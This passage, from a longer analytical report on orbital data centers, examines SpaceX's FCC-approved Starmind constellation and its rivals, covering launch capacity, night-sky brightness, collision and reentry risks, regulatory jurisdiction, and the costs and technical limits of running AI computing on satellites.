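The intervals match international rules for large constellations. The early deadlines are easy to meet, but the late ones are extremely hard. SpaceX has launched over 10,000 Starlink satellites since 2019, and it would have to launch that many about every 15 days in the two years before 2040. It could ease that pace by starting early. An operator that misses a deadline usually keeps the satellites it has but loses the right to add more, so SpaceX could still end up with a large constellation.

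Amazon, which is building its own internet constellation, told the FCC that the plan was speculative and would tie up orbits that others might need. SpaceX replied that Amazon was contradicting itself, since an unbuilt system can't block competitors. But a license can discourage competitors even if its holder launches nothing. SpaceX also made a stronger argument, that it claims no exclusive right to any orbit. Still, it can hold this license until late 2035 with a single working satellite.

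The license also doesn't establish whether Starmind can work as a business. It doesn't specify how much computing each satellite will provide, when customers can use it or what they will pay. EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026) points out that the order doesn't show that any Starmind satellite is operating.

### Starcloud, Blue Origin and Google

Starcloud, an American startup, has less regulatory permission than SpaceX but more experience with computing in orbit. Its first satellite, Starcloud-1, launched in November 2025 with an Nvidia H100, a chip that draws up to 700 watts. Starcloud used it to train a small language model and run Google's Gemma. This showed that a data center chip can work in orbit, but not that thousands of them could train a large model together.

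Starcloud has since applied to operate up to 88,000 satellites, according to the American Astronomical Society (2026), the main organization of professional astronomers in the United States. Blue Origin, the rocket company founded by Jeff Bezos, has applied for 51,600, and the society filed comments on that application too. The FCC is still reviewing other companies' proposals. If it approved Starcloud's and Blue Origin's applications in full, SpaceX would still have 88% of the three companies' satellites.

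Google is starting much smaller. In November 2025 it announced Project Suncatcher, which aimed to launch two test satellites, built with Planet and carrying Google's AI chips, by early 2027. In Google's longer-term design, satellites fly in clusters, a few hundred meters apart, because laser links can carry far more data over short distances.

Smith notes that the Secure World Foundation, which studies the sustainable use of space, lists nine companies, five of them American, with plans for orbital data centers.

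### The shortage of rockets

None of these companies can launch on this scale today. The Vulcan rocket failed on November 15 and could stay grounded for months. Around the same time, SpaceX paused Falcon 9 launches from Florida. Falcon 9 carries most of the world's satellites, so even a short pause can delay many companies.

SpaceX is counting on Starship, its much larger reusable rocket, which was still making test flights in November. A flight on November 14 ended with the rocket returning to Earth, according to a photo caption in *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026). If each Starship could carry 50 Starmind satellites, a number chosen only for illustration, SpaceX would have to launch about 14 times a day for two years to add 684 satellites a day.

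Launches would continue after 2040 to replace old satellites. Bruce Gagnon, an activist quoted in *FCC Approves One Million Musk Satellites* (Grossman, 2026), says SpaceX plans to bring the satellites down after five years. Maintaining a constellation of a million would then take 200,000 replacements a year, or 11 Starship launches a day if each carried 50 satellites.

The launch shortage hurts SpaceX's rivals more. Blue Origin has its own rocket, New Glenn, but Starcloud has to buy launches, and the largest seller is SpaceX. If Starship succeeds, SpaceX will control the cheapest launches, and its own constellation will be the largest one competing for them.

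### How bright the sky would get

Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, and fainter objects have higher numbers. If two objects have magnitudes $m_1$ and $m_2$, the light we receive from them differs by a factor of

$$\frac{F_1}{F_2} = 10^{\,0.4\,(m_2 - m_1)}$$

SpaceX aims to keep Starmind satellites fainter than magnitude 7, a limit that several astronomical organizations recommend. An object at magnitude 7 is about 40% as bright as the faintest stars most people can see in a dark place, which are about magnitude 6.

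SpaceX is testing shades and ways to angle the solar arrays and radiators to reflect less sunlight toward the ground. These methods have worked fairly well on Starlink, but Starmind satellites would be much larger. The International Space Station, which is 109 m long and flies lower, outshines every star in the night sky. Turning a solar array away from its best angle also reduces the power it generates, which a data center satellite needs most.

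A rough estimate based on the March layout puts 5,000 to 7,000 satellites more than 30 degrees above the horizon at any time in the tropics. Sunlight would reach those overhead for nearly two hours after sunset and again before sunrise. About 4,500 stars are visible at once from a very dark place. If the satellites were two magnitudes brighter than planned, reflecting about six times as much light toward the ground, people in the tropics would see more satellites than stars in the evening.

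The sun-synchronous satellites would look different, because they would form a band above the line between day and night. Near the equator, about 60,000 of them would still be above the horizon when the sky became fully dark. None would be higher than about 15 degrees, and they would all set within the next hour. Farther from the equator, the band would stay above the horizon all night in summer.

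Meeting the goal would protect most people's view of the sky, but not the images taken by large telescopes. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile can record objects of about magnitude 24 in a single exposure, some six million times fainter than magnitude 7. A satellite too faint for the naked eye would still leave a streak across its images. The observatory is also about 30 degrees south of the equator, near the latitude where half of the satellites would turn back north and so bunch together.

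Heat from the satellites' radiators would also be a problem for infrared telescopes, which would detect it even when the satellites were in Earth's shadow. SpaceX acknowledges this and says no widely accepted limits on such emissions exist. It is working with the National Science Foundation to develop some.

The American Astronomical Society told the FCC that nothing in SpaceX's reply resolved its concerns. After the approval, the society said it was "disheartened and dismayed".

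### Collisions

SpaceX argues that there is plenty of room because, by its calculation, the constellation would occupy 0.005% of the space between altitudes of 500 and 2,000 km. It gets this figure by drawing a tube 1 km wide around each orbital plane and adding up the volume of the tubes. The arithmetic is right, but the figure doesn't measure the risk of collision. Collisions happen where orbits cross, and the 30-degree planes would cross one another constantly. How often collisions happen depends on how fast objects sweep through the region and how much there is for them to hit.

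A simple formula gives the expected number of hits on satellites by one object that can't steer:

$$N = n\,\sigma\,v\,t$$

Here $n$ is the number of satellites per cubic kilometer, $\sigma$ is each satellite's cross-sectional area, $v$ is the collision speed and $t$ is the time. The lowest band in the March layout would have one satellite per 40,000 km³. If each had a cross-sectional area of 500 m² (a guess, since SpaceX hasn't published the figure) and the collision speed were 5 km/s, a fragment that stayed in the band would hit about two satellites a year.

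This is a pessimistic case, because it assumes that the satellites never dodge. SpaceX's satellites steer around objects that radar can track, and the company sets a very cautious threshold for when they do. But they can't avoid fragments too small to track. Most of those that hit a satellite would make a small hole in a solar panel, while a few would hit something vital.

The worst outcome is a chain reaction in which each collision creates fragments that cause more collisions. NASA scientists Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais described this in 1978. Gagnon says Starmind would "virtually guarantee" it. That greatly overstates the risk, which depends on how many satellites fail and at what altitude.

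SpaceX has a strong record on failures. It said in March that only one of its more than 10,000 satellites in orbit was inactive. However, Starlink satellites fly low enough for air resistance to remove dead ones within a few years. At 1,000 km, air resistance would hardly help, so dead satellites would accumulate. If one in a thousand Starmind satellites died before SpaceX could remove it, each full generation would leave 1,000 dead spacecraft behind. SpaceX plans to release new satellites at low altitude and check them before they climb, which should catch many early failures but not those that happen years later.

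NASA raised concerns about collisions, disposal and laser light reaching sensitive instruments on its spacecraft. SpaceX promised to share its schedules and orbits with the agency. The FCC also requires SpaceX to report twice a year how many satellites are in orbit, how many have reentered and how often it acted to avoid a close approach.

### What burns up on the way down

With satellites that last five years, a full constellation would send about 550 a day into the atmosphere. SpaceX hasn't published the satellites' mass, but at one tonne each they would bring in 200,000 tonnes a year, compared with roughly 15,000 from meteoroids. Satellites also contain much more aluminum than meteoroids do, and it burns to form fine particles of aluminum oxide, which can help destroy ozone.

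Nobody knows how much harm that would do. SpaceX points out that the FCC has relied on studies by the European Space Agency, which found the effect of burning satellites negligible compared with that of other human activities. But the FCC used those studies to license constellations of thousands of satellites, and the finding may not hold for a million larger ones.

Some pieces might also reach the ground. The usual US standard allows each reentry a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring or killing someone. At 200,000 reentries a year, satellites that only just met it would cause

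$$200{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 20$$

casualties a year on average. SpaceX has committed to steering its satellites so that they come down over the ocean, which would cut the number enormously as long as they still respond to commands.

Sending old satellites into disposal orbits would avoid both problems but leave more junk around Earth. Putting them in orbit around the Sun would avoid the junk as well, but it would take a lot of fuel.

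SpaceX also says it will deploy the system in phases and watch for effects on the atmosphere before expanding. This is sensible because 100,000 satellites would produce a tenth of the pollution of the full million and give scientists something to measure. But the FCC considers these effects outside its jurisdiction, so SpaceX would probably have to decide whether they were bad enough to stop.

SpaceX described its competitors' estimates of collision risk as "baseless fearmongering". The Center for Space Environmentalism (2026) wrongly accused it of using the phrase to dismiss environmental concerns. SpaceX called questions about the atmosphere reasonable, though it had few answers to them.

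### The fight over environmental review

In July, DarkSky International, Environment America and Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility asked the FCC to study the combined environmental effects of all these constellations. Their *Petition to Initiate Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement on Orbital Data Center Applications* (2026) relies on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to examine the environmental effects of major decisions. The FCC approved Starmind without such a study, according to Common Dreams' *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval* (2026). In its order, the FCC said any effects on the environment or astronomy are outside its jurisdiction.

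SpaceX had argued that the law exempts decisions with effects "located entirely outside of the jurisdiction of the United States", and that satellites in orbit clearly qualify. The word "entirely" is the weak point in this argument, because people would see the satellites from the ground and particles from reentry would drift through the air above the United States. An expert told CBS News, in *Would filling space with orbital data centers ruin the night sky?*, that the satellites "would be visible from everybody's backyard".

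SpaceX also argues that the FCC's rules exempt satellite licenses from detailed review unless someone shows extraordinary circumstances. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the FCC's decision to license 7,500 Starlink satellites without a detailed study, partly because SpaceX was working to make them fainter. Starmind would be over 130 times as large, which opponents can plausibly call extraordinary. SpaceX says the FCC doesn't need to review the effects of launches because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) already does.

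SpaceX also claims that orbital data centers are the most sustainable way to meet demand for AI because they need no grid power or cooling water. That may be true of their operation, but to support the broader claim, SpaceX would also have to count the launches, reentries and replacement satellites, as the environmental groups want the government to do.

Opponents in the United States and abroad are looking for ways to overturn the license, according to *Pollution and collision risks* (Pultarova, 2026). Staff in the FCC's Space Bureau issued the license, so opponents normally have to ask the commissioners to review the decision before they can go to court.

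### Who gets to decide

The FCC had received nearly 1,500 comments on SpaceX's plan by March 11, according to Via Satellite. The main objectors were astronomers, environmental groups and competing satellite companies, while opponents in the local votes were mostly neighbors worried about bills, noise and land. People living near a launch site could have similar complaints about Starmind.

The objectors also have much less power than voters in a town like Grove City:

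| | Large data center in Grove City, Ohio | Starmind |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block it | A majority of the city's voters | The FCC |
| How the public takes part | By voting | By sending written comments |
| What the decision covers | Anything voters care about | Mainly radio use, debris and deadlines |
| Who lives with the effects | Mostly people nearby | People around the world |

A voter doesn't have to give a reason, but someone who sues the FCC has to show a concrete injury, which is difficult when the harm is a risk spread over everyone. In 2022 the same appeals court rejected Viasat's claim about collisions because it considered the danger too speculative.

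There are good reasons not to let towns decide. A satellite passes over thousands of them every day, and if each had a veto, nobody could launch anything. A national agency can also hire experts on interference and debris. But the FCC says two of the public's main concerns aren't its job, and no other agency is clearly responsible for them. The American Astronomical Society wants the FCC to consider astronomy for this reason. The American Institute of Physics quotes a critic of another FCC satellite decision who says the government still hasn't settled who should authorize and supervise activities in space.

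The FCC has authority over Starmind because it licenses radio, which SpaceX expects to use only when a laser link fails. If the satellites used only lasers, it would be unclear which US agency had to approve them.

The FCC has also been openly enthusiastic about the plan. While the agency was still taking comments, its chairman, Brendan Carr, publicly criticized Amazon for opposing the application. In July the FCC adopted rules that replace its traditional process with what it calls a "licensing assembly line". Faster decisions help small companies that can't wait long, but they also give the public less time to examine a plan as large as SpaceX's.

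Voters can still influence the FCC indirectly. The president appoints its commissioners and Congress writes its laws, so a new Congress could require it to consider the night sky or the atmosphere. People in other countries lack even this indirect influence. Canadians, for example, had no vote on the first Starmind satellites, which Boucher reports would fly just below Canadian ones. A United Nations committee is studying how satellites affect astronomy and will discuss it every year through 2029. Any resulting agreement would bind only the countries that accepted it.

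## How much ground computing orbit could replace

Computers in orbit could take over nearly all the routine analysis of satellite images, but that wouldn't noticeably reduce the electricity that data centers on the ground use. Orbital data centers could replace much more ground computing, but each gigawatt of capacity would require about 40,000 tonnes of satellites like today's, and some kinds of computing would still run badly in orbit.

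### What onboard processing would remove

A 1 GW campus draws as much power as 100 million computers like the 10-watt Edge1. If each of the 16,910 satellites in orbit in January carried an Edge1, the computers would draw 169 kilowatts in total. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) models a modern AI data center using 120-kilowatt racks, so all those computers would draw less power than one and a half racks.

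Power is only a rough guide to work, so it helps to estimate how much energy the image analysis itself takes. Suppose Planet ran an aircraft detector on everything it collects, under these assumptions:

- Planet collects 30 TB a day, the figure its chief executive, Will Marshall, gives in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Data Centers In Space?*
- All of it consists of pictures like the one of Alice Springs, 16,000 pixels square and 384 MB each. That makes 78,125 pictures a day.
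- The computer draws 60 watts, about the most that the largest Jetson Orin uses.
- The detector takes half a second, as it reportedly did on Pelican-4, to process a whole picture.

The average power is then

$$P = \frac{78{,}125 \times 0.5\ \text{s} \times 60\ \text{W}}{86{,}400\ \text{s}} \approx 27\ \text{W}$$

The half second may have covered only one of a picture's 625 tiles. If so, the power needed is 625 times as high, or about 17 kW, which is still only one three-millionth of the 55 GW that the world's data centers draw on average. Running a hundred different detectors on every picture would take 1.7 MW.

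Describing the pictures in words takes more power. A vision-language model that runs for 22 seconds at 60 watts on each of a picture's 320 larger tiles would need about 380 kilowatts to describe Planet's whole daily output. If all satellite operators together collected a hundred times as much as Planet, describing it all would take 38 megawatts, or 0.07% of data centers' average load. Ground servers might use several times more or less energy for the same job, but the share would still be tiny.

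Planet would also have to keep its archive on the ground. A large hard drive holds about 30 TB and draws about 8 watts. Planet fills one a day, so ten years of images need 3,650 drives, which draw 29 kilowatts. Storing the images may therefore take more power than searching them for aircraft.

Computing on relay satellites could grow somewhat larger. The 40 Orin processors on Kepler's ten relay satellites draw at most 2.4 kilowatts in total. If SpaceX could spare 1 kilowatt on each of 10,000 Starlink satellites, it would have 10 megawatts, or 1% of the power a large data center campus uses. The network's own work would take up much of that. Keeping copies of popular files in orbit would reduce how often they have to be fetched from the ground, but the originals would still have to be stored there.

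### How much radiator a megawatt needs

Orbital data centers have no such ceiling, because an operator can keep adding satellites. But each satellite has to radiate away its heat. A radiator of area $A$ at temperature $T$, in kelvins, sheds

$$Q = \varepsilon F \sigma A T^4$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the emissivity, the fraction of a perfect radiator's output that the surface emits at the same temperature, and $F$ is the view factor, the share of the radiator's field of view that is cold sky. The constant $\sigma$ is $5.67 \times 10^{-8}$ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power.

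Turyshev uses an emissivity of 0.9, a view factor of 0.85 and a temperature of 350 K, or 77°C. Each square meter then emits 651 watts, and 1 MW of heat requires

$$A = \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{651} \approx 1{,}500\ \text{m}^2$$

His base case is less forgiving. It adds 25% to the power for pumps, pointing and electrical losses, and it has each square meter absorb 150 watts from the Sun, the Earth and the spacecraft itself:

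$$A = \frac{1{,}250{,}000}{651 - 150} \approx 2{,}500\ \text{m}^2$$

Saxena's report on the New Orleans panel gives 13,000 square feet per megawatt, or about 1,200 m². That figure comes from SatNews, which assumes a radiator at only 20°C. A cooler radiator should be larger, and at 20°C Turyshev's ideal formula gives 3,100 m². The lower figure works only for a perfect panel that radiates from both faces and absorbs nothing. Turyshev counts each square meter of radiating surface once, so if both faces of his panels worked equally well, they would need half the area he gives. On that basis the estimates are much closer:

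| Estimate | Temperature | Losses included | Panel area per MW of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SatNews | 20°C | None | 1,200 m² |
| Starcloud | 20°C | Imperfect surface, absorbed heat | 1,600 m² |
| Turyshev, ideal | 77°C | Imperfect surface and view | 750 m² |
| Turyshev, base case | 77°C | The same, plus absorbed heat and 25% more power | 1,250 m² |

The World Economic Forum (2026) reports that Starcloud's figure comes from the company's own white paper. The panel report's number nearly matches Turyshev's base case, but only by coincidence, because his much hotter radiator roughly offsets the losses he includes.

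Heat flows only from hot to cold, so without a heat pump the radiator has to be cooler than the chips. Forethought notes that modern AI chips slow down at about 83–85°C and puts the practical limit for the coolant at perhaps 40–60°C. Turyshev's 77°C is therefore optimistic for today's chips, and the 97°C in Van Berkel's cooling estimate, which comes from a claim by Elon Musk, is more optimistic. SatNews quotes an industry paper as saying that a radiator at 60°C needs half the area of one at 20°C, but the formula gives a saving of 40%.

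The consultancy BCG is more cautious and estimates that a 100-kilowatt satellite would need a radiator of roughly 400 m². It expects lighter radiators to cut that by up to 30%, and better cooling loops by another 40%, which would leave as little as 168 m². SpaceX has shown a design with a 110 m² radiator. By Forethought's figures, a two-sided panel of that size would shed about 95 kilowatts at 40°C.

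Large radiators are also easy to puncture. If small debris makes one hole per 10,000 m² per year (an invented rate), the chance that a 2,500 m² radiator gets through five years without a hole is

$$e^{-0.0001 \times 2{,}500 \times 5} = e^{-1.25} \approx 29\%$$

Engineers would have to divide the coolant system into sections that valves can close off, and the valves and extra pipes would add mass. So cooling makes the satellites bigger and heavier, but not impossible to build.

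### Mass per kilowatt

Turyshev adds up the mass of everything a satellite needs to deliver 1 kilowatt to its computers in an orbit with almost constant sunlight:

| Part | Kilograms per kilowatt |
|---|---|
| Solar panels | 16.9 |
| Radiators | 12.5 |
| Batteries | 0 |
| Structure, propulsion, links, shielding and packaging | 5–30 |
| Total | 34–59 |

Half of the satellites in SpaceX's March layout would fly in other orbits and spend up to a third of the time in shadow. By Turyshev's equations, batteries for that time in shadow and the extra panels to charge them would add about 13 kg per kilowatt, assuming the batteries store 200 watt-hours per kilogram.

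SpaceX's newest Starlink design supports a figure near the low end of his range. Van Berkel lists the V3 satellite at 2,000 kg, and Forethought puts its solar power at about 50 kilowatts, which works out to about 40 kg per kilowatt. Van Berkel puts its power at 100 kilowatts, but he assumes solar cells with 30% efficiency. Musk's goal is 100 kilowatts per tonne, or 10 kg per kilowatt.

Data centers' average power demand is growing by at least 10 GW a year. At 40 kg per kilowatt, putting that growth in orbit would mean launching 400,000 tonnes a year, or about 2,700 Starship flights carrying 150 tonnes each. Forethought reports that federal approvals for Starship's launch sites allow 145 flights a year, enough to launch about half a gigawatt of computing.

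### The launch bill for one gigawatt

SpaceX's list price for a Falcon 9 is $74 million for up to 22 tonnes, or about $3,400 per kilogram. Van Berkel expects Starship to bring the price down to $200. With 1 million kilowatts to a gigawatt, the cost of launch alone is:

| Mass per kilowatt | Mass of 1 GW | At $200/kg | At $3,400/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | 10,000 tonnes | $2 billion | $34 billion |
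| 40 kg | 40,000 tonnes | $8 billion | $136 billion |

Other estimates of today's launch cost are lower. Forethought uses about $1,500 per kilogram, and Marshall says launching on a reusable Falcon 9 costs about $1,000 per kilogram. At Marshall's figure, launching one gigawatt of capacity at 40 kg per kilowatt would cost $40 billion.

Turyshev's benchmark for data centers on the ground is $10–40 billion per gigawatt, which covers the building, cooling and electrical equipment but not servers or electricity. The launch figures omit far more: the satellites, the chips, the links to the ground, insurance and staff. Both ground and orbit need chips, so their cost mostly cancels out in a comparison, but the cost of the satellites does not.

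Van Berkel uses the lowest cost in the table, $2 billion, and calls it modest next to the $35–60 billion that a complete 1 GW site costs on the ground. This comparison understates the relative cost of orbit, because the ground figure includes $12–20 billion of computers, while the orbital figure includes neither computers nor spacecraft.

Free sunlight also saves less than it might seem to. Van Berkel puts the electricity for a 1 GW site at $0.6 billion a year, or $3 billion over five years. Avoiding the site's electrical equipment would save more, at $14–18 billion. But a ground site's building and power equipment can last 20 years, while satellites last about five. Over 20 years an operator would have to launch four fleets at $8 billion each, for a total of $32 billion.

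### What a satellite could cost and still compete

Turyshev turns this into a condition. Orbital computing can match the ground only if

$$(L + B)\,m + C \le G$$

where $L$ is the cost to launch a kilogram, $B$ is the cost to build a kilogram of satellite, $m$ is the mass per kilowatt, $C$ covers communications and operations, and $G$ is the ground benchmark per kilowatt. With $m$ at 40 kg and $C$ at zero, launching and building together have to cost no more than $250–1,000 per kilogram. The Falcon 9 list price is 3.4 to 13.5 times too high before anyone has built a satellite.

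Suppose the ground benchmark is $20,000 per kilowatt, which allows $500 per kilogram of satellite. If launch on Starship cost $200 per kilogram, the manufacturer would have $300 left to build each kilogram of solar panels, radiators, lasers and thrusters. By comparison, a new airliner costs roughly $1,000 to $2,000 per kilogram. Every $1,000 per kilowatt spent on communications or operations would reduce the allowance by another $25 per kilogram.

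If a satellite weighed only 10 kg per kilowatt, the same benchmark would allow $2,000 per kilogram, and Starship's price would matter much less. Most of the disagreement about cost is therefore about whether anyone can build very light or very cheap satellites.

### How much data can cross the link

Users on Earth also have to get their data up and their results down. Turyshev measures this as the data exchanged with the ground for each kilowatt-hour the computers use. His example is a 1 MW satellite with a laser that sends 200 gigabits a second at its peak. A ground station is in view 20% of the time, and at least one of four sites has clear sky 94% of the time. The link loses another 30% to errors and reconnecting. On average that leaves

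$$200 \times 0.2 \times 0.94 \times 0.7 \approx 26\ \text{gigabits a second}$$

If the computers are busy 80% of the time, the limit is 14.8 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour. For a 10 MW satellite with the same laser, the limit would be a tenth of that.

The limit is tighter for some jobs than for others. If a chatbot's question and answer total 10 kilobytes and take 0.3 watt-hours to compute, the chatbot moves about 0.03 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour, less than 1/400 of the limit. A video server that sends 100 gigabits a second while drawing 500 watts moves 90,000 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour, about 6,000 times the limit.

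Turyshev considers interactive services poor candidates for orbit, but a text chatbot that doesn't need large files from the ground seems to be an exception. A user couldn't wait for the satellite to pass over a ground station, so the operator would need relays, which SpaceX plans to use. The margin between text chat and Turyshev's limit would also disappear in under three years if the energy for each answer keeps falling tenfold a year, as the IEA finds for a given task, and messages stay the same size.

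Stored data is a much worse fit, because drives use little energy for the amount of data they hold. Reading a 30 TB drive once a year would move about 430 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour, almost 30 times the limit. Only backups that almost nobody reads would stay below the limit.

### Why chatbots are easier to move than training

The difficulty in training a large model in orbit is the links between satellites. Training needs little contact with the ground once the data are in orbit. Text of 15 trillion tokens takes up about 60 TB, which Turyshev's example link could carry in five hours if it uploaded as fast as it downloads.

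Van Berkel compares 8,000 racks on the ground with 8,000 satellites, each roughly equal to a rack. On the ground, several layers of switches let any rack exchange data with any other at high speed. Each satellite has lasers pointed at four neighbors in a flat grid, or six in a cube-shaped one, and messages hop from satellite to satellite.

To compare the networks, he imagines cutting each in half and asks how much data could cross the cut each second. When a trillion-parameter model trains across all the racks, each rack works on different text and calculates corrections to the model's parameters. All the racks then have to average their corrections before the next step. If a step covers about a million tokens, the machine can do around 500,000 operations for each byte that crosses the cut. Multiplying the two figures gives the fastest training each network allows, here in exaflops, or billions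 of billions of operations a second:

| Network | Data across the cut | Fastest training the network allows |
|---|---|---|
| Ground racks | 28,800 TB a second | 14,400 exaflops |
| Satellites in a cube | 10 TB a second | 5 exaflops |
| Satellites in a flat grid | 2.25 TB a second | 1.1 exaflops |

The chips on the ground reach about 2,000 exaflops, so their network doesn't limit their speed. The satellites have nearly the same chips but would run about 400 times slower in the cube and 1,800 times slower in the flat grid. Van Berkel calls the model crude and says only that training in orbit could cost over 100 times as much as on the ground.

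Van Berkel's satellites use Starlink's current lasers, which carry 100 gigabits a second. Google envisions links 100 times as fast between satellites flying close together, which would raise the cube's speed to 500 exaflops, a quarter of the speed on the ground. Packing more chips into fewer satellites would lower the speed, since fewer links would cross the cut. He also suggests adding satellites that serve only as switches, to copy the ground network's layout, but thousands of lasers would have to stay precisely aimed.

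Van Berkel sees no obvious alternative to the averaging step, but he is probably too pessimistic. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers published DiLoCo, a method in which groups of chips train separately for hundreds of steps before they exchange results. If satellites exchanged data 500 times less often, then according to his formula the network would no longer be the bottleneck in the cube, though it still would be in the flat grid. But the first tests of DiLoCo used models thousands of times smaller than his, and training this way may produce a worse model for the same amount of computing.

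Inference avoids most of this because users' questions are independent of each other. A satellite that can hold the whole model can answer by itself. A trillion-parameter model takes about 2 TB of memory, and van Berkel says serving many users quickly takes a handful of racks today. He expects more efficient chips to bring that down to one satellite in the near term. Small models can already run and train on one satellite, as Starcloud-1 has shown.

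### Whether the hardware can run for decades

Ward claims that orbital hardware can run for decades, and Google's radiation tests give this some support. Google put its AI chips in a proton beam and saw the first memory irregularities at 2,000 rads and no permanent faults up to 15,000. Behind 10 mm of aluminum at an altitude of 550 km, a chip would absorb about 150 rads a year, so it would take about 13 years to reach 2,000 rads.

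Radiation is much stronger in higher orbits. Forethought estimates a dose of 1,000–2,000 rads a year at 800 km behind the same shielding, which would cause memory problems within two years. About half of the satellites in SpaceX's March layout would fly even higher, so they would need heavier shielding or more radiation-tolerant memory.

Ordinary breakdowns are a bigger problem. Meta saw about 9% of its AI chips fail per year in a large ground cluster, where technicians could replace them. A satellite that lost 9% of its chips each year, with no repairs, would have 62% left after five years. The rate in orbit could be lower, because not every fault that stops a training run destroys the chip. It could also be higher, because launch and radiation can cause additional failures.

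Solar panels wear out too. Forethought assumes that the cheap silicon cells Starlink uses lose 8% of their output a year. The best space-grade cells lose only about 0.2%, but a gigawatt's worth would cost $50–100 billion, compared with $200–500 million for silicon. An operator who bought them could have power for decades but could not compete with data centers on the ground.

Meanwhile, new chips keep getting better. If they do about 20% more computing per watt each year, the rate in one of Turyshev's examples, a satellite ages like this:

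| Age | Chips still working | Output of silicon panels | Computing per watt, compared with a new chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 62% | 66% | 37% |
| 10 years | 39% | 43% | 14% |
| 20 years | 15% | 19% | 2% |

An old satellite can still be worth keeping because its sunlight is free, while an old server on the ground uses electricity that a newer one would use more efficiently. But the owner can't count on 20 years of income to repay the launch. In Turyshev's model, if 10% of satellites fail each year over a five-year mission, the cost of the computing they deliver rises by 27%, or by 93% when obsolescence is included.

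Scientific American reports that onboard chips would need replacing about every five to six years. The startup Sophia Space claims its computing tiles will last 30 years. If the chips failed at Meta's rate, 6% would still work after 30 years. The 30-year claim is more plausible for a small computer like Edge1, which runs cool and may need to do only one simple job.

### If Starship becomes cheap

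Supporters expect most of these costs to fall. Marshall cites a study that Planet did with Google to put the break-even point at a launch cost of $200–300 per kilogram. He predicts that most spending on computing will go to orbit within ten years. Planet is building Google's test satellites, so he has a stake in orbital computing.

Forethought has no satellites to sell and gives a fuller breakdown. It estimates that Starship would cost about $475 per kilogram if SpaceX threw away the whole rocket each time, $93 if each half flew ten times, and $51 if each flew 25 times. Its totals for 1 GW over five years include $25.6 billion of computers in every case:

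| Option | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| Ground, on the grid | $37.6 billion |
| Ground, with its own solar and gas power | $36.8 billion |
| Ground, with its own solar power and batteries | $42.5 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250/kg | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100/kg | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $50/kg | $30.3 billion |

The orbital figures allow for failed chips, and the two cheaper ones also assume lighter servers. Forethought's analysis agrees with Turyshev's more than its far more hopeful results suggest. Its launch counts imply about 40 kg per kilowatt, the same as his. In its $100 case, everything except the computers costs $9.4 billion, or about $235 per kilogram, which just meets the strictest version of Turyshev's condition.

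After paying $100 per kilogram for launch, the manufacturer would have about $135 to build each kilogram of satellite, perhaps a tenth of what a kilogram of airliner costs. Mass production could bring satellite costs closer to that, and Forethought expects much of the savings to come from cheap solar cells and simple radiators. But nobody has yet built a data center satellite at that price, and SpaceX was still test-flying Starship in November.

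### Lighter panels

The World Economic Forum rejects putting a radiator on the back of a solar array, partly because the heat would have to travel from the chips to the far ends of the array. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, 2026) describes a design that avoids this problem by spreading the chips across the array as well.

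Each panel in the design would be 1.7 m square, with solar cells on the front, 1 kilowatt of chips in the middle and a radiator on the back. Water inside the panel would evaporate at the chips and condense elsewhere, spreading the heat without a pump. The radiator would also support the solar cells, so they would need no separate frame. The design weighs about 9 kg per kilowatt. One Starship could carry a 16 MW satellite that unrolls to 2.2 km and handles over 7,900 chatbot sessions at once.

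At that mass, launching a gigawatt would cost $1.8 billion at $200 per kilogram. Punctures would also matter less, since a hole would disable only one of about 16,000 panels. But engineers would have to develop almost every part, including the chips and the solar cells. The satellite would fly at 1,000 km with only 3 mm of plastic over the chips. Forethought expects radiation at that altitude to degrade chips within a year or two, even behind much thicker aluminum. Heavier shielding or a lower orbit could help, though at 600 km Earth's heat would make the radiators slightly less effective.

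Gaalema and colleagues designed the satellite for inference only, because the connections between panels are too slow for training.

### What a shortage of ground power is worth

If a company can't get power on the ground for years, it may pay extra for computing in orbit. Forethought reports that the wait for a grid connection can reach five years in many parts of the United States, and that local opposition had blocked or delayed projects worth over $98 billion by mid-2025.

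A company can also avoid the grid by building its own power plant. xAI had its Memphis data center running in 122 days with gas turbines on site. By Forethought's figures, a site with its own solar power and batteries costs about $5 billion more than one on the grid. As long as land and equipment for such sites are available, the grid shortage can add no more than about $5 billion to the value of a gigawatt of computing in orbit. With launch at $250 per kilogram, a data center in orbit would still cost $5.7 billion more than the solar and battery site.

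Widespread state bans could change this, because a site with its own power plant still needs land where data centers are legal. A chip shortage would give neither orbit nor the ground an advantage, since a gigawatt of computing needs the same number of chips in either place.

### What could move, by workload

The table assumes that ground data centers remain available as an alternative. Of the workloads listed, only chatbot inference is both large enough to matter to the electricity supply and reasonably well suited to satellites.

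| Workload | Ground work it could replace | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Image filtering | Almost none, at most 17 kilowatts for one detector on all of Planet's images | Practical now, and worthwhile where the downlink is full |
| Alerts | Almost none | Practical now for some targets, given a relay or a nearby antenna and few false alarms |
| Relay-hosted tasks | About 10 MW if 10,000 satellites each spared 1 kilowatt | Communications customers already pay for the satellites, and the computers need little extra power |
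| Chatbot inference | Potentially many gigawatts | The model fits on one satellite, relays are always in reach, launch costs about $100/kg and satellites become very cheap or very light |
| Model training | Small models now, the largest ones probably not for many years | Lasers about 100 times faster than Starlink's, or training methods that exchange far less data |
| Data storage | Almost none | Satellite data used in orbit, or backups that almost nobody reads |
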